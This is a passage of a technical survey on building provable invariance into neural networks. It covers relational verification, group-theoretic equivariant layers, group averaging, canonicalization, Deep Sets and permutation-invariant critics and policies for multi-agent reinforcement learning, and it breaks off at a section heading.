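# Provable Invariance by Construction: Equivariant Architectures, Group Averaging and Input Canonicalization

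## Relational guarantees and the mathematics of symmetry

A machine-learning model is provably invariant by construction if its design guarantees that it treats certain related inputs alike, whatever weights it learns in training. Examples of related inputs are copies of a photograph rotated by different multiples of 90 degrees, or a sentence before and after two of its words are swapped. Image-recognition researchers have used this approach for about a decade, and others have since applied it to language models, where the need for it is easy to demonstrate.

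Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four small language models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so a four-option question appeared four times with only the order of the options changed. They set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero. GPT-4.1 mini still changed its answer on a fifth of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B on more than half.

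A single run cannot show this fault. Suppose a model is asked to pick the capital of France from a list of cities, and it picks Paris. We can tell from the transcript that the answer is right, but not what the model would have picked if Paris had been listed third. To find that out, we need a second run with the cities reordered.

A *hyperproperty* is a statement about several runs of a program at once, and a *relational guarantee* is a proved hyperproperty about a model's outputs on two or more related inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applies hyperproperties to neural networks. One example is global fairness, which requires the network to put any two applicants in the same class if they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and hardly at all in anything else. A counterexample to global fairness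 is therefore a pair of applicants, whereas a single input can violate an ordinary safety property, such as the requirement that the network's confidence in its answer always exceeds some threshold.

Such a guarantee does not ensure correctness. A model that always picks the alphabetically first option is unaffected by the order of the options, but it would fail a multiple-choice exam. Whether a model can satisfy the guarantee depends on which inputs count as related. Athavale and colleagues point out that if "related" means "close together", an ordinary classifier cannot satisfy it, because somewhere two nearly identical inputs must fall on opposite sides of a class boundary. They therefore require agreement only where the network is confident. Reordering avoids this problem. Four options have 24 orderings, and a model can treat all 24 alike without constraining its answers to other questions.

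### Checking the network after training

The obvious way to obtain a relational guarantee is to train the network first and then prove the property of the finished weights. Most verification tools handle statements about one input, so the usual first step is *self-composition*, which feeds x to one copy of the network and x′ to another and treats the two copies as a single network of twice the size. The relational property of the original network is then a property of the combined network on the single input (x, x′).

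Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, add a third quantity for each neuron, the difference between its values in the two copies. Their verifier, SABRE, starts from a known limit on how much the two inputs differ and carries upper and lower limits on the differences layer by layer to the output. The arithmetic is easy until it reaches a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. When the limits do not determine a sign, the verifier must either accept a loose estimate, which may cause a false alarm, or split the problem into two cases and run again on each.

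That splitting is why the approach scales badly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches a verdict may have to work through exponentially many cases. Self-composition also doubles the size of the network to be verified. Memory is another limit. For an image classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the verifier's bookkeeping took about 1.5 gigabytes. They also ran it on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but that transformer had about 75,000 parameters, whereas a language model has billions. Fukuda and colleagues' largest network had 9,518 neurons. Given between seven minutes and two hours per problem, SABRE and the older tool it builds on settled 319 of 817 problems.

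Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified for it concern altered pixels in one image at a time, and the vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. Relational properties involve several applications of the same network, and the competition's standard language for specifying properties could not express them until the 2026 edition.

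Text poses its own difficulty because a prompt is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), not a point with a neighbourhood around it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

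*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) shows that a verifier can still prove something about a full-size language model. For models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the tool computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt passes a given check, such as leaking no private data. The bounds hold only for that prompt, so running the tool on two orderings of one question would compare those two orderings but prove nothing about other questions.

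### Building the property in

The alternative is to arrange the computation so that the property holds for any weights. The proof then depends only on the arrangement, so it applies to a network of any size, and further training cannot undo the property. Ordinary language models lack this guarantee because they receive the options in a sequence. As *Maya a1* (2026) notes of a small model that answers typed questions, "nothing in the weights guarantees that an option's position is irrelevant".

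A designer who builds a property into the architecture must choose it in advance, and can choose only one that some construction can guarantee. A verifier can instead check an existing network and, when the property fails, may return a pair of inputs that violates it. Wadhwa and colleagues raise a different objection, that safety by construction can significantly degrade a model's capabilities. However, Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, report that language models designed to ignore the order of options were at least as accurate as ordinary models after fine-tuning. The two claims are probably compatible, because Wadhwa and colleagues have safety measures of every kind in mind, and the effect of a built-in symmetry on capabilities should depend on whether the task has that symmetry.

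### A group with two elements

Most of these designs are based on group theory. The smallest useful example is a group of two transformations of a sentence: e leaves the sentence unchanged, and g swaps "left" and "right" wherever they appear. *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) uses this swap on networks that translate commands into actions, and similar swaps on pairs such as "he" and "she".

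A *group* is a set of transformations that contains "do nothing", the result of performing any two of its members in succession, and, for each member, a member that undoes it. The set {e, g} is a group. It contains e, which does nothing, and the four possible successions, ee = e, eg = g, ge = g and gg = e, all give members of the set. The last holds because swapping the two words twice restores the sentence, so g undoes itself, as does e. Textbook definitions also require associativity, (ab)c = a(bc), which holds here because both sides equal g when g occurs an odd number of times among a, b and c, and e otherwise.

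A *group action* is a rule for how each member of the group transforms each input. It must satisfy ex = x and g(hx) = (gh)x, so that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their product gh. For the swap of "left" and "right", the only nontrivial case is g(gx) = (gg)x = x, which holds because a second swap undoes the first. For example, "turn left" becomes "turn right" and then "turn left" again. Replacing every "left" by "right" while leaving "right" alone is not a group action, because it turns both "turn left" and "turn right" into "turn right", and no rule can recover the original sentence.

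The *orbit* of an input is everything the group can turn it into. The orbit of "turn left" contains "turn left" and "turn right", while the orbit of "jump twice" contains only "jump twice". The *stabilizer* of an input is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged, which is {e} for "turn left" and the whole group {e, g} for "jump twice". In a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabilizer equals the size of the group, here 2 × 1 and 1 × 2. An exam question with four different options has an orbit of 24 orderings. If two of the options are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so the stabilizer has two members and the orbit has only 12.

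A function f is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group, so it gives the same output across an orbit. It is *equivariant* if f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. For example, if "left" and "right" are swapped in the command "turn left twice", the number of turns ought to be invariant, since it is still two. The list of movements for a robot to carry out ought to be equivariant, with left and right swapped there too. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves every output unchanged. A multiple-choice question calls for both, because when the options are reordered, the text of the chosen option should stay the same and its letter should change to match its new position. Hanna and Feng therefore translated each choice back into the option it stood for before they counted a change.

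### Three constructions

Symmetric layers put the property into every step of the network:

f(x) = r(φₙ(… φ₂(φ₁(x)) …)), where φᵢ(gx) = g φᵢ(x) for every layer and r(gz) = r(z).

A transformation of the input passes through each equivariant layer φ until it reaches the last step, r, which is invariant and so discards it. Set-LLM has this structure: Egressy and Stühmer prove that their altered attention layers are equivariant to reordering the options, and the final layer of a language model is already invariant. This approach requires changing the inside of the network, and the group has to act on the internal vectors as well as on the text.

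*Group averaging* leaves the inside alone. It takes any model f that returns numbers, such as scores or probabilities (nobody can average "A" and "C"), and runs it on every transformed copy of the input:

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summing over every g in the group G,

where |G| is the number of transformations. For the word swap this is just ½(f(x) + f(gx)). If f gives "turn left" a score of 0.9 and "turn right" a score of 0.7, F gives both 0.8. The proof of invariance takes two lines. For any h in G,

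F(hx) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g(hx)) = (1/|G|) · Σ f((gh)x)

= (1/|G|) · Σ f(kx) = F(x), where k = gh.

The second line holds because, as g ranges over the group, gh equals each member exactly once. This is because multiplying gh on the right by h⁻¹, the inverse of h, recovers g. In the two-element case, swapping the words in x only exchanges the two terms of the sum.

To make f equivariant, one undoes the transformation on each output before averaging, which gives F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹f(gx). The same substitution yields F(hx) = h F(x) if the group acts linearly on the outputs, as it does when it shuffles the entries of a list of probabilities. Basu and colleagues derive the same formula by looking for the equivariant model whose outputs are closest to those of f, in squared distance summed over all the transformed copies. The average is the solution when the transformations preserve length.

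*Canonicalization* runs the model only once, on a fixed representative of the orbit:

F(x) = f(c(x)), where c picks the same member of the orbit whichever member it receives.

For the swap, c can compare x with gx and keep whichever comes first in the alphabet, so that "turn left" and "turn right" both reach the model as "turn left". If the output should be equivariant, the program also has to record whether it swapped the words, and swap them back in the answer. Invariance again takes two lines:

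x and hx have the same orbit, and c depends only on the orbit, so c(hx) = c(x);

hence F(hx) = f(c(hx)) = f(c(x)) = F(x).

The first line relies on the group. Because h⁻¹ maps hx back to x, everything reachable from x is also reachable from hx. The second line does not need a group, since any c that sends two inputs to the same string makes the model treat them alike, whether or not a group connects them. The difficulty is then to find such a c.

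## Networks whose every layer respects a symmetry

The most familiar symmetric layer is the convolution, which image-recognition networks use to scan a picture for a pattern. On a row of pixels x, it slides a short list of weights ψ, called a filter, along the row and computes a weighted sum at each position:

y(i) = Σ ψ(j − i) x(j), summing over every position j.

If the pattern moves three pixels to the right, the response moves three pixels to the right too, because the filter meets the same numbers there and multiplies them by the same weights. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write out the proof for two-dimensional images. In one dimension it takes a single line. Shifting the row by t places replaces x(j) by x(j − t), so the new output at i is

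Σ ψ(j − i) x(j − t) = Σ ψ(k − (i − t)) x(k) = y(i − t), where k = j − t.

This is the old output moved by t places, except near the ends of the row, where pixels drop out of view.

### Equivariance as weight sharing

We can also start from the symmetry and work out which layers respect it. Joining the ends of a row of four positions makes a ring, and the shifts of a ring form a group. The shifts of an open row don't, because a shift pushes a pixel off the end and no other shift can bring it back. An unconstrained linear layer from the ring to itself is a 4 × 4 matrix W with 16 free weights, where W(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i. Let g be the matrix that moves every number one place round the ring. Equivariance requires W(gx) = g(Wx) for every x, which means Wg = gW.

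Now take an input with a 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere. Its output is column j of W. Moving the input one place puts the 1 at position j + 1, so the output becomes column j + 1. The constraint therefore forces column j + 1 to be column j moved down one place, with the bottom entry returning to the top. In symbols, W(i + 1, j + 1) = W(i, j). Once we choose the first column, the rest follows:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 |
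|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | a | d | c | b |
| output 2 | b | a | d | c |
| output 3 | c | b | a | d |
| output 4 | d | c | b | a |

Only four of the 16 weights remain free. Conversely, every matrix of this form commutes with g, since any input is a weighted sum of the four test inputs. It also commutes with the other shifts, because they are repetitions of g. On a ring of 1,000 positions, the constraint leaves a thousand free weights out of a million. A convolution with a three-weight filter is such a matrix with all but three of the free weights set to zero.

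The same argument works for any group that permutes a layer's inputs and outputs. Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, writes the constraint as BW = WA, where A and B are the matrices by which a group element g permutes the inputs and the outputs. Entry by entry, this becomes W(gm, gn) = W(m, n) for every output m and input n, so all output-input pairs in the same orbit share one weight. Outputs in the same orbit likewise share one bias, the constant that the layer adds to each of them. The ring layer therefore has five free parameters instead of 20.

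A larger group leaves fewer free weights. If we require equivariance to all 24 reorderings of the four positions, only two remain, one connecting each position to itself and one shared by all connections between different positions. Deep Sets, a network for unordered collections, uses this layer.

### Group convolution for quarter-turns

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects vertical edges responds strongly to a lamppost and hardly at all to the same picture turned on its side. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated picture with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original picture with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. A network could learn rotated copies of each filter, but nothing guarantees that it will, so their group convolution supplies them. It uses the group p4, which consists of all combinations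 of shifts and 90-degree rotations of a square grid.

The network begins with a *lifting layer*:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summing over every pixel y of the picture f.

Here g is a shift combined with a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, and ψ(g⁻¹y) is the filter rotated and shifted by g. The layer has one output for each position and orientation, whereas an ordinary convolution has one for each position. With a 3 × 3 filter, the layer uses the same nine weights in four orientations to produce four maps. If the image is rotated by 90 degrees, each map rotates by 90 degrees and the maps also change places in a cycle, so the response of the upright filter becomes the response of the filter rotated once, and so on.

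The *group layers* that follow receive four maps, so their filters need four planes, one for each orientation:

[F ⋆ Ψ](g) = Σ F(h) Ψ(g⁻¹h), summing over every h in the group.

To use such a filter in another orientation, the program turns each plane and moves the planes one place round the cycle. A 3 × 3 filter now has 36 weights. A single-pixel filter has only four, and its layer is the ring matrix above with orientations in place of positions. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, mix orientations with such a matrix in a modern image network.

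The proof of equivariance uses the same substitution as the proof for group averaging. For any u in the group,

Σ F(u⁻¹h) Ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ F(k) Ψ(g⁻¹uk) = Σ F(k) Ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = [F ⋆ Ψ](u⁻¹g), where k = u⁻¹h.

The left side is the layer's output on the transformed input. The right side is the original output evaluated at u⁻¹g, which is by definition the output transformed by u.

The network ends with *pooling*, which keeps the largest of the four orientation values at each position. A quarter-turn only reorders those values, so their maximum stays the same. The result is a single map that turns with the picture, which suits tasks such as outlining a tumour. To assign one label to the whole picture, the network also pools over positions.

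Each filter now has four times as many weights, so Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the total number of weights roughly constant. Each filter also produces four maps, so the layers carry twice as many maps as before and need about four times the arithmetic.

### Stacking the layers

Suppose that φ₁ and φ₂ are equivariant. Then

φ₂(φ₁(gx)) = φ₂(g φ₁(x)) = g φ₂(φ₁(x)),

so the two together are equivariant, and repeating the step extends the proof to any depth. If an invariant step r comes last, the whole network is invariant. The proof requires only that neighbouring layers agree on how g acts on the numbers that pass between them.

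A stack of linear layers is itself linear, so a useful network needs nonlinear steps in between, and the proof covers these only if they are equivariant too. The usual choice is to apply one function, such as ReLU, to every number separately. This is equivariant when the group only permutes the numbers, as p4 does, because reordering a list and then applying ReLU to each entry gives the same result as applying ReLU first and then reordering. But giving each of the four orientation maps its own bias would break the symmetry, and keeping only every second pixel reduces the guarantee to shifts by an even number of pixels.

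Entrywise functions can break equivariance when the group does more than permute hidden values. If g flips the sign of a hidden value of 3, flipping the sign and then applying ReLU gives 0, while applying ReLU and then flipping the sign gives −3. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong et al., 2024) classifies which functions are compatible with which group actions. Any continuous function is compatible with permutations. If the group also flips signs, the function must be odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x), as with tanh.

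A network with nonlinear entrywise functions can be invariant to all three-dimensional rotations, but its outputs provably cannot turn with the input. Such functions allow the group to act on the hidden values only by permutations and sign flips, of which there are finitely many. As a rotation grows smoothly from zero, the matrix that represents it cannot jump from one of these to another, so it must remain the identity.

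A nonlinearity can preserve equivariance by treating hidden values as vectors and changing only their lengths. *Norm* nonlinearities do this directly, and *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) contains a proof that they are equivariant whenever the group preserves length. *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) uses a *gated* nonlinearity, which multiplies each vector z by a number s between 0 and 1 that the network computes from rotation-invariant features. Because s doesn't change under a rotation g, s(gz) = g(sz), so the gated nonlinearity is equivariant.

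### From rotated digits to crystals

Cohen and Welling first tested their layers on 62,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, and the p4 version, with about as many weights, misclassified 2.28%. The best earlier result was 3.98%. Pooling over orientations after every layer raised the p4 network's error to 3.21%. According to Cohen and Welling, a network that discards the orientation of each part too early cannot detect whether the parts fit together.

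On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used a group that also includes reflections and reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports that it could not reproduce these figures and obtained errors of 13.10% and 8.06% instead. The symmetric network still had the lower error, by a larger margin.

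Simulating atoms is now a major use of equivariant networks. Rotating a crystal leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms, so a network's energy predictions should be invariant and its force predictions equivariant. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on up to 113 million atomic structures and tested how well they predicted the energies that determine whether a crystal is stable, using about 250,000 hypothetical crystals. The largest network, with 32 million parameters, had an average error of 19.7 millielectronvolts per atom, about as accurate as the best models of any design.

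### What the designer must supply

The designer must know the group in advance, and real data may not respect it fully. Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, study networks that identify the origin of particle sprays at the Large Hadron Collider. The underlying physics has Lorentz symmetry, which relates observers moving at different constant velocities, but the beam and the detector pick out particular directions. The researchers therefore give their equivariant networks fixed reference vectors, which let the networks learn to depart from the symmetry. On one large dataset, the equivariant network reached 86.6% accuracy, against 85.5% for a standard transformer, but took 16 hours to train instead of nine. With the reference vectors added, the symmetry guarantee holds only if they transform along with the particles.

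Every hidden layer also needs its own group action. In Cohen and Welling's design, each channel holds one value per rotation at every position, so it holds four values per position for quarter-turns and eight if reflections are included. The same approach would need 3,628,800 values per channel to cover every ordering of ten items. Cohen and Welling note that listing every transformation may not be feasible for a large group.

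Such networks usually require training from scratch, because the weights of an ordinary trained network do not obey the sharing pattern. Hölzl and colleagues had to pre-train their rotation-equivariant network separately to compare it with a pre-trained ordinary one, and after pre-training it lost the accuracy advantage it had when trained from scratch. Set-LLM, the order-independent language model, is an exception. Egressy and Stühmer changed which tokens attend to each other and how the model numbers their positions, so they could keep the existing weights.

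### Universality and its limits

Weight sharing this strict might exclude some functions that have the symmetry, as well as those that lack it. Ravanbakhsh proved that, for a finite group, a network with one hidden layer avoids this if each channel of that layer has one unit for every member of the group. Such a network is *universal*, meaning that with enough channels it can approximate any continuous function with the symmetry as closely as desired on any bounded region.

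The proof for invariant functions begins with an ordinary network f that approximates the target to within some error ε on the region and all its transformed copies. Let F be the group average of f. The target has the same value at x and at gx, so every term f(gx) of the average is within ε of the target at x, and so is F. F also has shared weights. A hidden unit of f computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is the nonlinear function, and F contains one copy of that unit for each g, computing σ(w·gx + b). Permuting x has the same effect as permuting w the opposite way, so the copies use the same weights in different orders. For a network with one hidden layer, group averaging and symmetric layers are therefore the same construction.

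Universality can fail when the hidden layer is smaller. Networks for unordered collections of n numbers normally have n rather than n! hidden units per channel. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) proves that with one hidden layer, such networks cannot approximate the product of four or more numbers, although the product does not depend on order. Each hidden unit receives one number xᵢ and the total s, so the output has the form F(x₁, s) + … + F(xₙ, s). If we write x₁x₂x₃x₄ in terms of sums of powers, one of the terms is the square of x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄², which no sum of that form can produce. A second hidden layer removes the limitation.

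Adding layers does not let a network combine numbers from different positions if no single layer combines them. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of filters one position wide. A network built from them can compute only (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), however many layers it has, so it cannot subtract the average from each number.

They also proved that an invariant network with an ordinary, unconstrained layer at the end can approximate every continuous function that gives the same output for inputs its earlier layers cannot tell apart. It cannot approximate functions that separate those inputs. For example, standard graph networks update each node from its neighbours. If all nodes start out alike, these networks cannot tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has two neighbours in both. They therefore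 cannot count triangles, even though the count does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The theorems also assume unlimited width, and Pacini and colleagues leave open whether training can efficiently find the weights that the theorems show to exist.

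## Order-independent networks for sets and teams of agents

The order of a list is often an accident of how someone recorded it. A laser scanner can list the points on a chair in any sequence without changing the chair. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed a network for such inputs with the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

The network φ turns each element separately into a list of numbers. The program adds these lists entry by entry, and a second network, ρ, computes the answer from the total. Reordering the elements only reorders the terms of the sum, which doesn't change the total, so ρ returns the same answer whatever the weights of the two networks.

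Zaheer and colleagues trained such a network to add up the handwritten digits in collections of at most ten images, then tested it on as many as 50. It was much more accurate on the longer collections than recurrent networks, which process the images one after another. It still got about 40% of the 50-image sums wrong, but that is roughly the rate we would expect from a network that misreads one digit in a hundred and adds perfectly.

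### How wide the sum must be

Zaheer and colleagues proved that a set can be reduced to a single number without losing information when its possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the words in a dictionary. Their φ turns element number c into 4⁻ᶜ. The set of elements 1 and 3 then has the total 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the positions of the 1s are the numbers of the elements present. Each set has a different total, so ρ can map the total to the answer for that set. This encoding requires that no element occurs twice, because four copies of element 2 have the same total as one copy of element 1.

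They conjectured that the form also covers every order-independent function on sets of real numbers. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that this fails when φ and ρ must be continuous, as they are in a neural network. The base-4 code does not help, because it gives neighbouring numbers unrelated codes. With continuous φ and ρ, a network needs a total with at least M entries to represent every continuous order-independent function of M real numbers, and M entries are enough.

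Their counterexample is the maximum. Suppose that φ and ρ correctly return the largest of any set of up to M numbers, and that two sets X and Y, each with M numbers, have the same total when φ is summed over their elements. Then ρ returns the same maximum for both. If we subtract φ of that maximum from both totals, the remaining numbers of X and Y also have equal totals, so they share a maximum too. Repeating this step M times shows that X and Y are the same set. The total therefore determines all M numbers, even though only the largest is needed. If we write each set in increasing order, this gives a continuous one-to-one map from an M-dimensional region to the space of totals. For topological reasons, that space must have at least M dimensions.

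To show that M entries are enough, Wagstaff and colleagues use the powers φ(x) = (x, x², …, xᴹ), whose totals determine the set. For example, if two numbers sum to 5 and their squares sum to 13, their product is (5² − 13)/2 = 6, so the numbers are 2 and 3. Once ρ can recover the numbers, it can compute any continuous function of them, including the product of four numbers. The one-hidden-layer networks that Pacini and colleagues studied could not compute that product, but ρ can because it can square a total.

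The lower limit on width also applies to approximation, as *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves for sets of real numbers. For sets of vectors, early constructions needed exponential width. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) proves that polynomial width is enough, and a construction by Dym and Gortler needs a width of only 2nd + 1 for n vectors of d numbers each. Syed, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) prove in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* that the width must be at least d(n − 1). At any smaller width, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that every network of this form misses by at least 1/2 on some input. For 100 points in three dimensions, the smallest sufficient width therefore lies between 297 and 601.

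These theorems place no limit on the complexity of φ and ρ. Under stricter assumptions, Zweig and Bruna proved that some order-independent functions need a width that grows exponentially with n and d. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) concludes that Deep Sets may be inefficient for such functions unless the elements can interact inside the network.

One way to let elements interact is to give φ several at a time and sum over every choice. If φ receives all n elements, a width of one is enough, because summing over all n! orderings is group averaging. If φ receives pairs, Syed and colleagues prove that the width must still grow at least in proportion to the square root of d(n − 2).

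### Attention without positions

Attention, the main component of a transformer, also compares elements in pairs. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, an attention layer turns the vectors x₁, …, xₙ into

yᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, summing over every j, where aᵢⱼ = exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) / Σ exp(Qxᵢ · Kxₗ), summing over every l.

The weight matrices Q, K and V are the same for every element. The number aᵢⱼ determines how much element j contributes to the new vector for element i, and for each i these numbers add up to 1 over j. If Q is zero, every aᵢⱼ equals 1/n and the layer takes a plain average.

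The layer is equivariant because the output for each vector x depends only on x itself and two sums over the whole collection, neither of which depends on order. If x moves from second place to fifth, its output also moves from second place to fifth and is otherwise unchanged. The other parts of a transformer block process each vector separately, so they are equivariant too, and by the stacking argument so is the whole transformer. Averaging the final vectors gives an invariant answer, because the average does not depend on their order.

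This holds only if nothing in the input or the layer depends on position. Text transformers normally add a position signal to each word, and language models also block attention to later words, so designs such as Set-LLM have to change both.

Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, worked out how large these networks must be. They considered order-independent functions of n points in d dimensions whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in input. An ordinary ReLU network needs about (1/ε)^(nd/2) parameters to approximate all of these functions to within an error ε. Deep Sets needs about the same number, and so do transformers for the equivariant version of the problem. By this measure, building in the symmetry neither reduces expressive power nor saves parameters. Siegel and colleagues attribute the differences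 seen in practice to how easily the networks train and how much data they need. They warn that their rates ignore constant factors, which could be large at realistic sizes.

### Critics for interchangeable agents

Data is especially hard to collect in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the cooperative multi-agent version, a team of agents earns a shared reward. If n agents are interchangeable and a network receives their observations as an ordered list, the same situation can appear in up to n! orderings, and an ordinary network has to learn from data that these are equivalent. With five agents that each have 30 possible observations, there are 24,300,000 ordered lists but only 278,256 unordered collections.

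Many methods use a *critic*, a network that estimates the team's future reward. During training, the critic receives every agent's observations and actions. Each agent's *policy*, the network that chooses its actions, receives only that agent's observations, and after training the agents act without the critic.

*PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019) uses a permutation-invariant critic. Each layer computes a new vector for every agent from the agent's own vector and the sum of the other agents' vectors, with the same two weight matrices for all agents. The critic then takes the maximum of each entry across agents and computes its estimate from the result. Its size hardly depends on the number of agents, and for 100 agents it had 46,000 parameters, compared with 413,000 for an ordinary critic.

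They compared it with MADDPG, a standard method with an ordinary critic, in simple simulated worlds where particles move around. They also trained the ordinary critic on shuffled data, so that it could learn from examples that order does not matter. In the navigation task, the agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks. Average rewards over five training runs were as follows, with numbers closer to zero being better:

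| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled data | Invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

With three agents, the gain from the invariant critic was not statistically significant, which makes sense because three agents have only six orderings. Shuffling made little difference at any team size. The guarantee covers only the critic's estimates. Liu and colleagues left the policies as ordinary networks, so the proof does not constrain how the agents behave.

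### Policies with invariant inputs and equivariant outputs

A policy often needs some outputs to be invariant and others to be equivariant. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a battle and can move or attack a particular enemy. Reordering the enemies in its observation should leave the score for moving north unchanged and reorder the attack scores in the same way.

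Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, obtained this by changing only the first and last layers of an existing policy network. The first layer computes

z = Σ xⱼ H(xⱼ), summing over every unit j in view,

where xⱼ holds the features of unit j and H is a small network that generates a weight matrix from them. The sum makes z invariant. The middle of the network turns z into a vector h, from which the program calculates the scores for moving, so these are invariant as well. By that point the order of the enemies has been lost, and the last layer must therefore look at the observation again. It scores an attack on enemy j as h · H′(xⱼ), where H′ is another small network. If enemy j moves to a different place in the list, its score goes with it.

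Hao and colleagues added these layers to QMIX, a widely used method for training a team from a shared reward, and tested them on eight of SMAC's hard and "super hard" battles. The modified version reached a 100% test win rate in almost all of them, which no earlier method had done. In a battle of five marines against six, it needed a quarter as many steps as a well-tuned QMIX to reach an 80% win rate. An ordinary QMIX network with more parameters than the modified one did no better than the original, so extra parameters do not explain the gain.

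Invariance alone did not help QMIX, which did worse when Hao and colleagues gave it either a Deep Sets input layer or a graph network like the one in Liu and colleagues' critic. Hao and colleagues blame the shared embedding, which applies one weight matrix to every unit. A toy problem supports this explanation. The network had to learn the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 30, and the Deep Sets version ended with a mean squared error of 1,401, compared with 6.3 for the version with generated weights.

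This failure comes from the choice of φ, not from the Deep Sets form, since Hao and colleagues' own first layer has that form, with φ(x) = x H(x). If φ only multiplies x by a fixed matrix, the total depends only on the sum of the two numbers, which is 6 for both 1 × 5 and 3 × 3. A φ that also output x² would be enough to recover the product.

A policy can also be symmetric across agents. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agents' separate policies with one network that receives every agent's observation and returns every agent's action. Each layer computes v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(mean of all x)) for agent i, where v and w are single layers that all agents share. In a simulated warehouse where four robots fetch shelves, the best network trained with the QPLEX method scored 23.20, and its centralized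 equivariant counterpart 44.57.

That comparison changes two things at once, since the new network is symmetric and also gives each robot information about the others. Xu and colleagues separated the two by comparing their equivariant network with an ordinary centralized one on a landmark task with four, five and eight agents. The equivariant network earned more reward in all three cases. With eight agents, it had 13,190 parameters and the ordinary one had 23,720.

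A symmetric policy network does not make the whole training process symmetric. QMIX, for example, uses a network to combine the agents' value estimates, and *SPECTra* (2025) points out that the standard mixing network is not permutation-invariant.

### Different roles and agent identifiers

Some agents are not interchangeable. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, half the agents are small and fast, half are big and slow, and collisions between the two kinds are penalized. The researchers gave the critic two extra learned numbers for each agent, shared by all agents of the same kind. The critic is still invariant to reordering the agents together with these numbers, but it can now treat a fast agent differently from a slow one. With 16 agents, the average reward improved from −3,410 to −1,826. With eight, the invariant and ordinary critics had the same score.

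A more drastic version gives every agent its own label. *HiComm* (2026), which uses a newer edition of SMAC with teams of five, includes each agent's slot number in its observation. An equivariant network that receives such labels is still equivariant, but the guarantee now covers only reordering the agents in the input with each label moving along with its agent. If agents 1 and 2 swap situations but keep their own labels, the network can respond differently.

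In other tasks the symmetry holds in most situations but fails in a few, for example because of an obstacle on one side of a room. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) handles this by training two models of the environment, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions disagree, the symmetry has probably failed, and a learned gate shifts control from an equivariant policy to an unconstrained one, so equivariance is no longer guaranteed there.

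### Identical agents that must act differently

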